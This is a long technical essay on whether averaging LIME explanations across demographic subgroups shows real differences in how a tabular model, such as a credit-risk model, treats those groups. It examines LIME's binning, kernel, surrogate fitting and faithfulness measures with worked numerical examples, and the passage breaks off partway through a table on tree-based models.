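# Comparing feature importance across subgroups with LIME in tabular prediction models

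## The question and the inference behind it

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to help people decide whether to trust a prediction and whether to trust the model that made it. For one case, such as a loan applicant, LIME assigns a number to each input of the model. Analysts often average these numbers within groups, such as women and men, and interpret a difference between the averages as a difference in how the model treats the groups. That interpretation depends on at least six assumptions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

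### A credit-risk model and its explanations

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. It has a table with one row for each past borrower and ten columns of features: income, age, sex, loan amount, loan term, existing debt, years in current job, recent late payments, housing status and number of open credit accounts. An eleventh column records whether the borrower defaulted. The bank trains a model on this table, for example one that averages the outputs of several hundred decision trees. Given a new row, the model returns a probability of default. For a 34-year-old woman who earns 42,000 a year and asks for 10,000 over three years, it might return 0.18.

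Nobody can work out the reasons for that 0.18 by reading several hundred trees. Practitioners call such a system a black-box model, and someone explaining it from outside can use only its inputs and outputs. A method that needs only these is model-agnostic, meaning it works on any kind of model. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) also distinguish global explanations, which aim to describe a model's overall logic, from local ones, which give the reasons for its decision on one row.

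LIME is a local method, meaning that it explains one prediction at a time. It feeds the black-box model many artificial variations of the woman's row and fits a simple linear model, the surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate's coefficient for a feature is that feature's LIME weight. A weight of −0.08 for income means, roughly, that her income lowers her predicted risk by eight percentage points compared with the other incomes that LIME tried. Ribeiro and his co-authors give the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether the grounds are sensible. They also warn that a feature can matter in one neighbourhood of the data and hardly at all in the model as a whole, or the reverse.

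LIME is a feature attribution method. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines such methods as those that quantify how input features affect a model's output. However, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), who include LIME's first author, write in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the field has no consensus on what "attribution" means.

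A subgroup is a set of rows that share one or more personal attributes, such as sex, race or age. An average of LIME weights over a subgroup describes more than one row but less than the whole model, and the weights were not designed for this use.

### Who compares groups, and why

Auditors of lending models have reason to compare feature importance across subgroups. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained default models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card records. The models passed three standard fairness checks. The researchers then computed attributions separately for men and women with SHAP, a relative of LIME that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, and ran t-tests on the differences. Age showed the widest gap (t = −6.98, with more influence for women), followed by education (2.40, more influence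 for men) and marital status (−2.09, more for women). They concluded that the models rely on different signals to assess men and women, even without an explicit gender label. This section examines that kind of inference, which matters most to the bank in lending.

Researchers have used LIME for similar purposes for years. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) uses a LIME explanation for one applicant in a German credit dataset as evidence that age weighs heavily in the prediction. *FairLay-ML* (2023) describes a model of census data in which gender had little direct influence, but LIME ranked the relationship status "husband" second among all features. So if a bank deleted the sex column from its data, its model might still distinguish women from men.

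Medical researchers have a different motive, since they want to know whether the same risk factors matter for all their patients. In *Machine Learning Analysis of Sex Differences in Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Risk Factors and Prognosis*, a study of people with calcified coronary arteries, chronic kidney disease had the highest average SHAP value among women (0.18), and diabetes had the highest among men (0.23). Like the bank's comparison, this one concerns a single model applied to two groups. *Early prediction of Alzheimer’s disease using longitudinal electronic health records* instead compares two models, one trained on women and the other on men. Visuospatial ability was among the ten strongest predictors only for women, and mood only for men.

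Finally, data scientists use such gaps to look for faults in the data. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) average local explanations, including LIME, within subgroups and search for features whose importance in a subgroup differs sharply from their overall importance. An analyst who finds such a feature might train a separate model for the subgroup, drop the feature, or investigate how it was collected.

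People also draw conclusions from the absence of a gap, and these can be mistaken too. *LIMIS* (2019) compares the absolute values of the coefficients in local linear explanations across groups in a dataset on American incomes, and reports no notable bias by gender, marital status or race.

Averaging LIME weights across patients needs no special software. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* averaged the absolute LIME weights of 50 randomly chosen patients. *XAI-Based Assessment of the AMURA Model*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, averaged LIME values over every subject in its validation set. Both used the averages to describe the whole model. Grouping the patients by sex before averaging would take one more line of code.

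### Three meanings of importance

Whatever the method, "income is more important for women" can answer at least three different questions. The first is whether the model's output changes when income changes. The second is whether income helps predict actual defaults in the data. The third is the causal question of whether raising people's incomes would prevent defaults.

Years in current job illustrates the differences. Suppose that older borrowers tend to have held their jobs longer, and that the bank's model uses age but does not use job tenure. The model's response to tenure is then zero, so the bank could replace that column with random numbers without changing any prediction. Tenure may still predict default well, because borrowers with long tenure repay more often. Neither fact shows whether keeping people in their jobs would help them repay, since steady people may both keep their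 jobs and pay their debts.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced this split with real records. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed SHAP-style attributions in two ways. The interventional version, which breaks the statistical links between features, gave BMI no importance. The observational version, which respects those links, gave BMI some importance because it correlates with features the model uses. Neither result is an error, since the interventional version is "true to the model" and the observational one is "true to the data". Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between them should depend on the application.

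The researchers favour explaining the model for loans, because a rejected applicant needs to know about the bank's model. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and had each hypothetical applicant reset features to the average one at a time, starting with the feature an attribution method ranked highest. Predicted default risk fell much further under the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking led applicants to change features that the model barely used. The observational ranking did better in genetics, where a biologist doesn't care about any particular model. It recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that the researchers had used to simulate a drug response.

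The mismatch can also run the other way, with a model that responds to a feature of no predictive value. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, construct a case. Let the outcome Y and the feature X₁ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let the model predict X₁ − X₂. On every real row the prediction is zero, so the mean squared error equals the variance of Y, which is 1. Now shuffle X₁ among the rows. The two copies no longer cancel, the prediction acquires a variance of 2, and the error rises to 3. Permutation importance, which measures this rise, assigns X₁ a value of 2, although X₁ carries no information about Y. (The model's dependence on X₁ appears only on rows that could never occur. LIME also queries models on artificial rows, so the case is less exotic than it looks.)

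Feature importance can address different questions about prediction. Ewald and her co-authors describe a doctor with several biomarkers who may ask which of them are associated with a disease, or which ones the clinic must still measure once it has all the others. A redundant biomarker is associated with the disease but doesn't need to be measured. Neither question establishes causation. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, state that feature importance does not imply a causal effect on the outcome, and the coronary study gives the same warning about its SHAP values.

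LIME explains only the model's response, because it fits the surrogate to the model's outputs and, in its standard form, does not use the recorded defaults. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that when the black-box model is linear, LIME's explanations are proportional to the model's coefficients and give no weight to features the model does not use, at least when LIME draws enough artificial rows. So if the bank's model were linear and ignored job tenure, tenure would get no weight, however well it predicted default. By contrast, *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from data and predictions without access to the model, so its attributions can be true only to the data.

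### Dwork's example

Chang and colleagues take their motivation from an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, which shows why feature importance might differ between groups. Bright students go into mathematics in a minority group and into finance in the majority. Someone who wants to find bright students with little effort can look for finance majors, and if the minority is small, this rule finds most of them. In the retelling by Chang and colleagues, the feature *is-finance-major* predicts talent in the population at large but not in the minority, and *is-math-major* does the opposite.

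In a hypothetical population of 900 majority students and 100 minority students, half of each group is bright. The bright majority students all study finance and the rest study mathematics, while the bright minority students all study mathematics and the rest study finance. The rule "select finance majors" is right about every majority student and wrong about every minority student, so its accuracy is 90 percent. It also selects exactly half of each group, so an auditor who compared selection rates would find no disparity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) used an early version of this example to make the point that an organisation can choose the wrong members of a group while keeping perfect parity, because it ignores who belongs to the group. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork stressed that such a rule is also less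 useful than one that treats minority mathematics students like majority finance students.

Chang and colleagues attribute the rule's unfairness to the two features differing in importance between the two groups. This is correct if importance means how well a feature predicts the outcome, but not if it means how the model responds to the feature, because the rule responds to a finance degree in the same way for every student. A LIME comparison of the groups ought to find no gap, even though the rule misjudges the entire minority. A model with access to group membership can learn to select financiers from the majority and mathematicians from the minority, which makes it right about all 1,000 students. Its response to a finance degree changes sign between the groups, so LIME ought to find a large gap in this model even though it is the better of the two.

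Real differences in how a model responds across subgroups exist, and anyone who finds one learns something about the model. No attribution method is enough on its own to establish whether the difference is unfair.

### The inference, premise by premise

Return to the bank. An analyst runs LIME on every borrower in a test set and averages the weights for income. The average is −0.09 among women and −0.05 among men, a gap of 0.04. The analyst reports that the model uses income differently for women and men. Written out, the argument needs these premises:

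1. A LIME weight reports how the model uses the feature for that person. If one woman's weight for income is −0.08, her income really does lower the model's output by about that much.
2. The weight is stable. Another run with a different random seed, or with slightly different settings, would return nearly the same number.
3. Averaging keeps the weight's meaning. Each weight comes from a separate surrogate, and the mean of thousands of them must still describe how the model uses income in the group.
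4. The gap between the averages reflects reliance and not composition. Women and men in the table may have different incomes, ages and debts, and a model that applies one rule to everybody can then produce different averages (a composition difference). The argument needs a reliance difference, in which the model responds to the same feature differently in the two groups.
5. The gap exceeds chance. It is larger than the gap that random variation, in the choice of borrowers and in LIME's own sampling, would tend to produce between two groups that the model treats alike.
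6. The explanations are equally faithful in both groups. LIME describes the model's behaviour as correctly for women as for men.

Conclusion: the model uses income differently for women and for men.

The conclusion concerns only the model's response. It does not establish whether income predicts default better among women, or whether anybody has suffered discrimination. Chang and colleagues offer their gaps as an aid to investigation "rather than as definitive proof of bias", and note that a correlation between a feature and the attributes that define the subgroup can produce part of a gap.

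More data can support only some of the premises. With ten times as many borrowers, the analyst can be far more confident that a gap of 0.04 exceeds chance, but if the weights misdescribe the model, the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Some errors do little harm. If LIME overstated the effect of income by 0.04 for every borrower, the error would cancel when the analyst subtracted one group's average from the other's, but if it did so only for women, the error would create the whole gap.

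## How LIME explains one row of a table

A woman earns 42,000 a year, and LIME gives her income a weight of −0.08. Whether this weight reflects how the model uses her income depends on how LIME calculates it. With the default settings for tables, LIME gets the weight by comparing the model's average output for her income range with its average output for all other income ranges. It takes both averages over thousands of artificial borrowers, most of whom have little in common with her.

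### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a row x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

- f is the black-box model. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class, such as "will default".
- G is a family of models that a person can read, and g is one member of it. LIME normally uses linear models.
- π_x measures proximity to x. It is close to 1 for a perturbed row that resembles x and smaller for one that does not.
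- L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood that π_x defines.
- Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, for example by the number of features with non-zero coefficients.

"Argmin" means that LIME picks the g for which the sum in brackets is smallest, so it trades accuracy near x against simplicity. For L, the 2016 paper uses a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed rows z:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

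The surrogate g takes as its input z′, a simplified description of the perturbed row z made of 0s and 1s. The proximity is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. When σ is small, only rows very similar to x have much influence on the fit.

For text, the simplified description records which words of the original are still present, and LIME perturbs a document by deleting words. Ribeiro and his co-authors set Ω to infinity for any surrogate that uses more than K words. They approximate the solution by choosing K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitting the weights of those words by least squares. They also name two limits. A model may be too non-linear for any linear surrogate, even close to x. The simplified description may also leave out information the model relies on. For example, no list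 of present and absent image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

Most models cannot make a prediction from a borrower's row if the income is missing, so tables need another kind of description. The 2016 paper covers text and images, but the version for tables is in LIME's software library. Garreau and von Luxburg wrote out its steps and analysed them mathematically.

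### Bins and perturbed rows

LIME first cuts each continuous feature in the training table at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which normally gives four bins with a quarter of the borrowers in each. If the cuts for income fall at 20,000, 28,000 and 40,000, the woman's income of 42,000 is in the top bin. LIME also stores each bin's mean, standard deviation and limits.

To make a perturbed row, LIME does the following for every feature:

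1. It draws a bin at random, with a probability equal to the bin's share of the training table.
2. It draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
3. It records a 1 if the bin is the same as the explained row's bin, and a 0 if it is not.

The black-box model receives the values and returns a prediction, but the surrogate receives only the 0s and 1s. A perturbed borrower who earns 150,000 therefore counts as having the same income as the woman, while one who earns 39,900 counts as different. LIME makes 4,999 such rows and puts the woman's own row, coded as all 1s, at the top.

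For a categorical feature, such as housing status, LIME draws each category in proportion to its frequency in the training table. If the woman rents, perturbed rows that also have "rents" get a 1 and the rest get a 0. According to *lime tabular*, a copy of the library's source file for tables, the user must declare which columns are categorical, and the library treats all others as continuous. If the bank stores housing status as 0, 1 and 2 and the analyst doesn't declare it as categorical, LIME will bin the codes as if they were quantities.

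A feature can have fewer than four bins. If 80 percent of borrowers have no recent late payments, all three percentiles are zero. The library merges the identical cuts and keeps two bins, "none" with 80 percent of the borrowers and "more than none" with 20 percent. Because it draws values from a continuous distribution, it may generate a borrower with 1.7 late payments for the model to score.

LIME draws each feature's values independently of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two features can therefore be highly correlated in the training table but uncorrelated in the perturbed rows. With quartile bins, one perturbed borrower in 16 combines an age from the youngest quarter with a job tenure from the longest quarter, although the bank may have no such customer. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes such unusual combinations from values that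 known constraints rule out, such as a negative age. Binning prevents most impossible values, because every draw stays between the lowest and highest values in the training table, but it doesn't prevent unusual combinations.

### How local the explanation is

LIME next decides how much influence each perturbed row has on the fit. With bins, the squared distance between a perturbed row and the explained row is simply m, the number of features whose code is 0. The library computes the influence as

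exp(−m / (2 × width²))

which has an extra 2 compared with the formula in the 2016 paper.

Sources give different default widths. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. The code in *lime tabular* uses 0.75√d, as does *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which compares LIME with two of its variants. For the bank's ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives 2.74 and the code gives 2.37. Some packages built on LIME set their own width. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the same explainer and sets the width to 25. The table shows the resulting influence of a perturbed row when the data has ten features.

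| Features outside the explained row's bins | Width 2.37 (code) | Width 2.74 (printed formula) | Width 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The difference between 2.37 and 2.74 matters little, because neither width makes the explanation very local. At the code's default width, a perturbed borrower who shares none of the woman's bins still has 41 percent of the influence of one who shares all of them. This figure doesn't depend on the number of features, because the squared default width grows in proportion to it. With four equal bins per feature, a quarter of the perturbed borrowers fall into the woman's income bin. After the kernel weights are applied, these borrowers have about 27 percent of the total influence with the code's width and 26 percent with the printed one. At a width of 25, the kernel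 has practically no effect.

Only the coding remains local in a default explanation. LIME codes each perturbed row by whether its values fall in the same bins as the explained row's values, so a borrower in another income bin gets a different comparison, even though the perturbed rows come from almost the same population.

### Fitting the surrogate

LIME now has 5,000 rows of 0s and 1s, each with a model output and a measure of influence. It fits a linear model to them by ridge regression, the default according to LIME's official documentation. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty constant is 1, which is very small compared with thousands of rows, and it shrinks the weight of a quartile-binned feature in the bank's table by about 0.2 percent. Garreau and von Luxburg treat the result as ordinary least squares.

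Before this final fit, LIME selects features. The default maximum is ten, so the bank's explanations contain every feature. If the analyst asks for six or fewer, the library adds features one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit. For larger numbers, it fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The lasso procedure from the 2016 paper is also available as an option. A feature that isn't selected has no weight in that explanation, so averaging weights over many borrowers requires either asking for all the features or deciding how to handle the missing weights.

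The analyst also has to know which class LIME explains. Unless the analyst chooses another, it is the class with index 1, which for the bank might be "default" or "repay". The two probabilities add up to one, so each feature's weight for "repay" is its weight for "default" with the opposite sign.

### What the weight measures

LIME's weights depend on random sampling, but Garreau and von Luxburg proved that they converge to fixed values as the number of perturbed rows grows. These values depend on the black-box model, the row's bins and LIME's settings. The theorem requires that the model's outputs are bounded, as probabilities are, and that LIME fits the weights without a penalty.

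The theorem's estimate of how many perturbed rows this takes is extremely cautious. It exceeds 10¹⁶ for ten features, four bins and outputs between 0 and 1, but far fewer rows are enough in practice. In simulations with linear models of 10 and 20 features, the researchers ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 perturbed rows per run, and the average weights agreed with the theory.

The general expression is long, but it becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all perturbed rows have equal influence:

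β_j = p/(p − 1) × ( E[f | feature j in the row's bin] − E[f] )

β_j is the weight of feature j and p is the number of bins. E[f] is the model's average output over all perturbed rows, and the other average covers only those rows whose value for feature j lies in the explained row's bin. The factor p/(p − 1) is there because E[f] includes the row's own bin. Once it has corrected for that, the weight equals the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it.

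With a narrower kernel, the weight is still the average output inside the bin minus the average outside it, but both averages count some rows more heavily than others. The weight is also this difference when bins are unequal in size or the feature is categorical. If the row describes a woman, for example, the weight of "sex" is the average output for perturbed rows with the value "female" minus the average for those with the value "male".

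Suppose the kernel is wide and the model's average outputs in the four bins of existing debt, from lowest to highest, are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The overall average is 0.25. For a borrower in the lowest bin, the formula gives 4/3 × (0.10 − 0.25) = −0.20.

| Borrower's debt bin | Average output in this bin | Average output in the other three | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 0.300 | −0.20 |
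| Second | 0.20 | 0.267 | −0.067 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.233 | +0.067 |
| Highest | 0.40 | 0.200 | +0.20 |

Every step up in debt adds the same 0.10 to the predicted risk. Yet LIME gives the four borrowers four different weights, none of them 0.10 and two of them negative. A negative weight means that the borrower's bin has a lower average output than the others, not that more debt would lower the risk.

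For this reason, a LIME weight is not a slope. If the four averages were instead 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40, the risk would jump at the median and be flat everywhere else. A borrower in the lowest bin would still get −0.20, because the other three bins would still average 0.30. Moving this borrower up one bin would raise the predicted risk by 0.10 in the first model but would not change it in the second.

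The weights also don't depend on where a borrower's value falls within a bin. Garreau and von Luxburg show that any two rows with the same bins in every feature get the same explanation, apart from random noise. With ten continuous features and four bins each, LIME can therefore produce at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, different explanations, apart from that noise. But a tiny change in a feature can change the explanation a lot if it moves the borrower across a bin boundary.

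### Linear models and unused features

The clearest results concern models in which each feature makes its own separate contribution to the output. For such an additive model, the weight of a feature depends only on that feature's contribution. If the contribution is also linear, with coefficient λ_j, the weight is

β_j = λ_j × (average of feature j in the row's bin − mean of its averages in the other bins)

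where the averages are those of the values LIME draws. The kernel width has dropped out, so this formula holds for narrow and wide kernels alike.

Suppose the bank's model is linear and each extra 1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.002. Let the average incomes in the four bins be 16,000, 24,000, 32,000 and 64,000. The woman is in the top bin, whose average is 40,000 above the mean of the other three, so her income weight is −0.002 × 40 = −0.08. Borrowers in the three lower bins get weights of +0.048, +0.027 and +0.005, from the lowest bin up. A man who earns 39,000 is in the third bin, so his income weight is almost zero, although he earns only 3,000 less than the woman and the model applies the same coefficient to both.

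The man's weight nearly vanishes because his bin's average is close to the mean of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this cancellation with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins per feature, LIME gave clear weights to the features of a row near the centre of the data. With five, the row fell into the middle bin of every feature, and all ten weights dropped to nearly zero. They regard this as a defect because changing the bins should not remove features that the model uses from the explanation.

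When LIME draws enough perturbed rows, it gives zero weight to any feature that a bounded model doesn't use, even if the model is non-linear. In a test of this, a non-linear model trained on wine data used all but six of the features, and LIME gave those six weights of about zero, with some scatter from the sampling.

LIME keeps unused features out of the explanation by drawing each feature independently, though this also produces unrealistic rows. If the bank's model uses age and ignores job tenure, perturbed borrowers with long tenure have the same mix of ages as everyone else, so the model's average output is the same in every tenure bin. If LIME drew realistic borrowers, those with long tenure would be older and their average output would differ. Tenure could then receive some of the weight that should go to age, because a 0/1 code for the age bin does not capture everything the model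 does with age.

### When the effect of a feature depends on another

Each LIME weight is based on averages over perturbed rows in which all the other features also vary. This makes no difference in an additive model, but it matters a great deal when the model responds to income differently for women and men, which is what a comparison of subgroups is meant to detect.

Suppose that half the borrowers in the training table are women. An income in the top bin lowers a woman's predicted risk by 0.20 compared with the other bins, but income has no effect on a man's. When LIME explains a woman's row, it draws the sex of each perturbed borrower at random, so about half of them are men. With ten features and the code's default width, the kernel raises the women's share of the influence from 50 to 52 percent. The woman's income weight is then about 0.52 × (−0.20) = −0.104. For a man in the same income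 bin, the women's share is 48 percent and the weight is about −0.096. Their LIME weights therefore differ by less than 0.01, although the model's response to income differs by 0.20.

LIME can even get the sign of an effect wrong. In Dwork's example, the better model favors a finance degree in the majority of 900 students and penalizes it in the minority of 100. Assume that group and major are the only features and that half of all students take each major. For a minority student, studying finance instead of mathematics turns a selection into a rejection, an effect of −1. But when LIME explains that student's row, majority students have 85 percent of the influence. A finance degree helps them and hurts the minority students, who have the other 15 percent, so LIME gives finance a weight of 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.70. For a finance student from the majority, the weight is +0.87. Both weights are positive,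 so the explanations don't show that the effect reverses between the groups.

These figures follow from the default sampling and kernel, so changing the settings can help, but the changes have drawbacks. In the bank's example, a kernel width of 0.5 would raise the women's share of the influence around a woman's row to 88 percent. But if all the other features have four bins, the 4,999 perturbed rows together would then have less influence than the woman's own row, and the ridge penalty, normally negligible, would pull all the weights towards zero. Alternatively, the analyst could build one explainer from the women's rows and another from the men's, so that sex never varies within an explanation. The income bins would then be quartiles of women's incomes in one and of men's in the other, unless the analyst fixed common boundaries in advance.

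The kernel width can also change the weights in less predictable ways. Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature in the wine data whose weight changed sign as they varied the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that, for a random forest trained on German credit data, slightly changing the width could substantially change the weights.

### LIME without bins

If users switch off binning, LIME draws each continuous feature from a normal distribution and gives the surrogate the actual values, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The comment at the top of *lime tabular* describes this procedure, although it is not the default. Categorical features keep their 0/1 codes.

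A weight is now much closer to a slope, the change in the model's output when the feature increases by one standard deviation. In the linear example, income has a standard deviation of 30,000, so every borrower gets an income weight of −0.002 × 30 = −0.06. This includes the low earners, whose weights were positive, and the man on 39,000, whose weight was near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without bins gives explanations close to those of gradient methods, which calculate the model's slope directly.

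For a nonlinear model, a feature's weight depends on where LIME measures the slope. By default, LIME draws the perturbed rows from normal distributions centred on the training table's averages, and the explained row affects the fit only through the kernel. With ten continuous features and the default width, the kernel moves the centre of the perturbed rows only 15 percent of the way from the average borrower to the explained one. The weight is then roughly the model's average slope over a broad range of fairly typical borrowers. The `sample_around_instance` option centres the distributions on the explained row instead.

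Without bins, LIME can also generate impossible values. Burger tested a sampler that, like this option, adds normal noise to an existing row, using 250 people from American census data, five numerical features and 5,000 perturbed rows per person. Of these rows, 72.9 percent broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that capital gains and capital losses cannot be negative. Most people in the data have zero for both, so noise makes each of them negative half the time, and about three rows in four end up with at least one negative value. Preserving the correlations between the features did not help (73.2 percent).

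These choices change what a weight means, so a reader who wants to interpret a published LIME weight needs to know at least the binning, the kernel width and the sampling scheme. Knowing only that a study used LIME is not enough, because implementations differ. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the R package *iml* does not use bins, while another R package, *localModel*, makes new bins for each row it explains.

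### How SHAP differs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as players in a cooperative game. It takes the model's expected output when only some features are set to the explained row's values, and measures how much that output changes when one more feature is set to its value in the row. A feature's SHAP value is the average of this change over all the orders in which the features could be added. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for the row and its average output. LIME weights do not have this property, because rows with the same bins share a surrogate even when the model's outputs for them differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes kernel SHAP, a common way of computing SHAP values, as a special case of LIME's regression with a different kernel and no penalty, and notes that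 LIME's own kernel does not satisfy the axioms that define Shapley values. Kernel SHAP also works without bins. For a linear model, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between the row's value and the feature's average. If the average income is 34,000, the woman's 42,000 gets −0.002 × 8 = −0.016, and a borrower who earns 90,000 gets −0.112. LIME with bins gives both of them −0.08.

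## Whether a LIME weight reports what the model does

The bank's argument holds only if each LIME weight reports how the model uses a feature for one person. Apart from random variation between runs, the woman's income weight of −0.08 is a correct comparison of averages over perturbed borrowers. An analyst is likely to read it as meaning that her own predicted risk would be about 0.08 higher if her income fell in another bin. Even if the bank's model is linear, that is about twice the correct figure. The other three bins have an average income of 24,000, so moving her there from 42,000 would raise her predicted risk by 0.002 × 18 = 0.036. LIME's figure is larger because it uses the average income in her bin, 64,000, instead of her own. The two figures can differ much more with non-linear models.

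### What faithfulness means

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the black-box model does, and plausible if it makes sense to a person. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, warn that a plausible explanation can still fail to capture the model's reasoning. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, probably because asthmatic patients had received the quickest treatment. A faithful explanation of this model would list asthma as a reason for low risk, which doctors would find absurd, so they would know not to use the model.

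Faithfulness also differs from the model's accuracy, since a faithful explanation of a bad model describes its bad rules. Pereira and colleagues trained three kinds of models on 32 tabular datasets, then explained rows that all three classified correctly and rows that all three got wrong. They found that explanation quality was only weakly related to how well the models predicted, and they suspect that the dataset's complexity matters more. A bank whose model predicts well therefore can't assume that its explanations are good.

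An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. A procedure that returned the same ten numbers for every borrower would be perfectly stable, whatever the model did. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measured both properties for explanations of a neural network. On a dataset of Californian house prices, repeated LIME explanations of the same row were almost identical (an average cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means the same direction), but the linear surrogates accounted for only 30 percent of the variation in the network's outputs.

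### What the measures miss

The simplest check is to compare the surrogate's output with the black-box model's for the explained row, but the outputs can match even when the weights are wrong. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*. They devised it for networks that generate their own linear weights, but the arithmetic holds for any surrogate. Suppose the model is x₁ + 3x₂ and the row is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4, so the output is 14. A surrogate with weights 7 and 0 also gives 14, although the true effects are 1 and 3.

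Comparing outputs on nearby rows can reveal the error. If x₁ rises to 3, the model gives 15 and the surrogate gives 21. But this works only if the features vary separately. If x₂ were twice x₁ in every row, both formulas would reduce to 7x₁ and their outputs would always match. LIME avoids this problem by drawing each feature independently.

The same check can also count against the best weights LIME can produce. Rows with the same bins share a surrogate, which gives them all the same output. Suppose the linear model predicts a risk of 0.18 for the woman and 0.084 for a borrower who earns 90,000 but is otherwise like her. The surrogate gives both the same number, so it must be off by 0.048 or more for at least one of them, even though LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to its coefficients.

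A broader measure compares the outputs over all the perturbed rows. Bodria and colleagues define fidelity for surrogate methods in this way, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the model's average output over the perturbed rows. A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant.

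LIME's weights can be right even when R² is low. For example, a model might depend only on existing debt and predict risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in the four debt bins. Under a wide kernel, the best surrogate for a borrower in the lowest bin predicts 0.10 inside the bin and 0.30 outside it, with an R² of 0.60. For a borrower in the second bin, it predicts 0.20 inside and 0.267 outside, and R² falls to 0.07. In both cases, the weight is the difference between the two averages. R² is low for the second borrower because a single 0/1 code can't represent four levels of risk.

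If the black-box model has coefficients, an analyst can compare the explanation with them. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) do this in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, which studies whether explanations are equally good for different subgroups. They calculate what share of the k features with the largest weights are also among the k with the largest coefficients. This measure ignores the size of each weight and the order within the top k. With ten features and k = 5, even a random explanation scores 0.5 on average. The score can also be lower because LIME bins features. The man who earns 39,000 has an income weight near zero, so income may drop out of his top features even if it has the largest coefficient in the model.

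Most black-box models have no such coefficients, so Dai and colleagues use the prediction gap for them. They leave the top k features unchanged, add random noise to the rest and record the average absolute change in the model's output. The change should be small if the other features are unimportant, but it will also be small if the model is flat around the row, whichever features the explanation ranks highest. Tree-based models are often flat there because their output changes only when a value crosses a threshold.

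Other measures replace or shift one feature at a time and compare the change in output with the feature's weight. Pereira and colleagues used one that runs from −1 to 1 and found that feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Feature ablation replaces each feature with a baseline value and reports the change in output. This is nearly the same calculation as the measure, and the researchers attribute the high scores to that similarity. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular classification problems, notes that having many measures to choose from still leaves users unsure how to proceed.

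### Tree-based models

LIME's good theoretical results for additive models do not apply to the bank's model, because its decision trees combine features. A tree divides the feature space into rectangular regions and gives every row in a region the same output. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME can assign a large weight to a feature even where the model's output is constant.

Suppose a decision tree predicts a risk of 0.70 for borrowers in both the lowest quarter of income and the highest quarter of debt, and 0.10 for everyone else. The table compares LIME's weight for debt, under a wide kernel, with the difference in predicted risk between the same debt bins when the borrower's income stays fixed.

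| Income | Debt | Model's output | Own debt bin minus the others, income fixed | LIME weight for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | Highest quarter | 0.70 | +0.60 | +0.15 |
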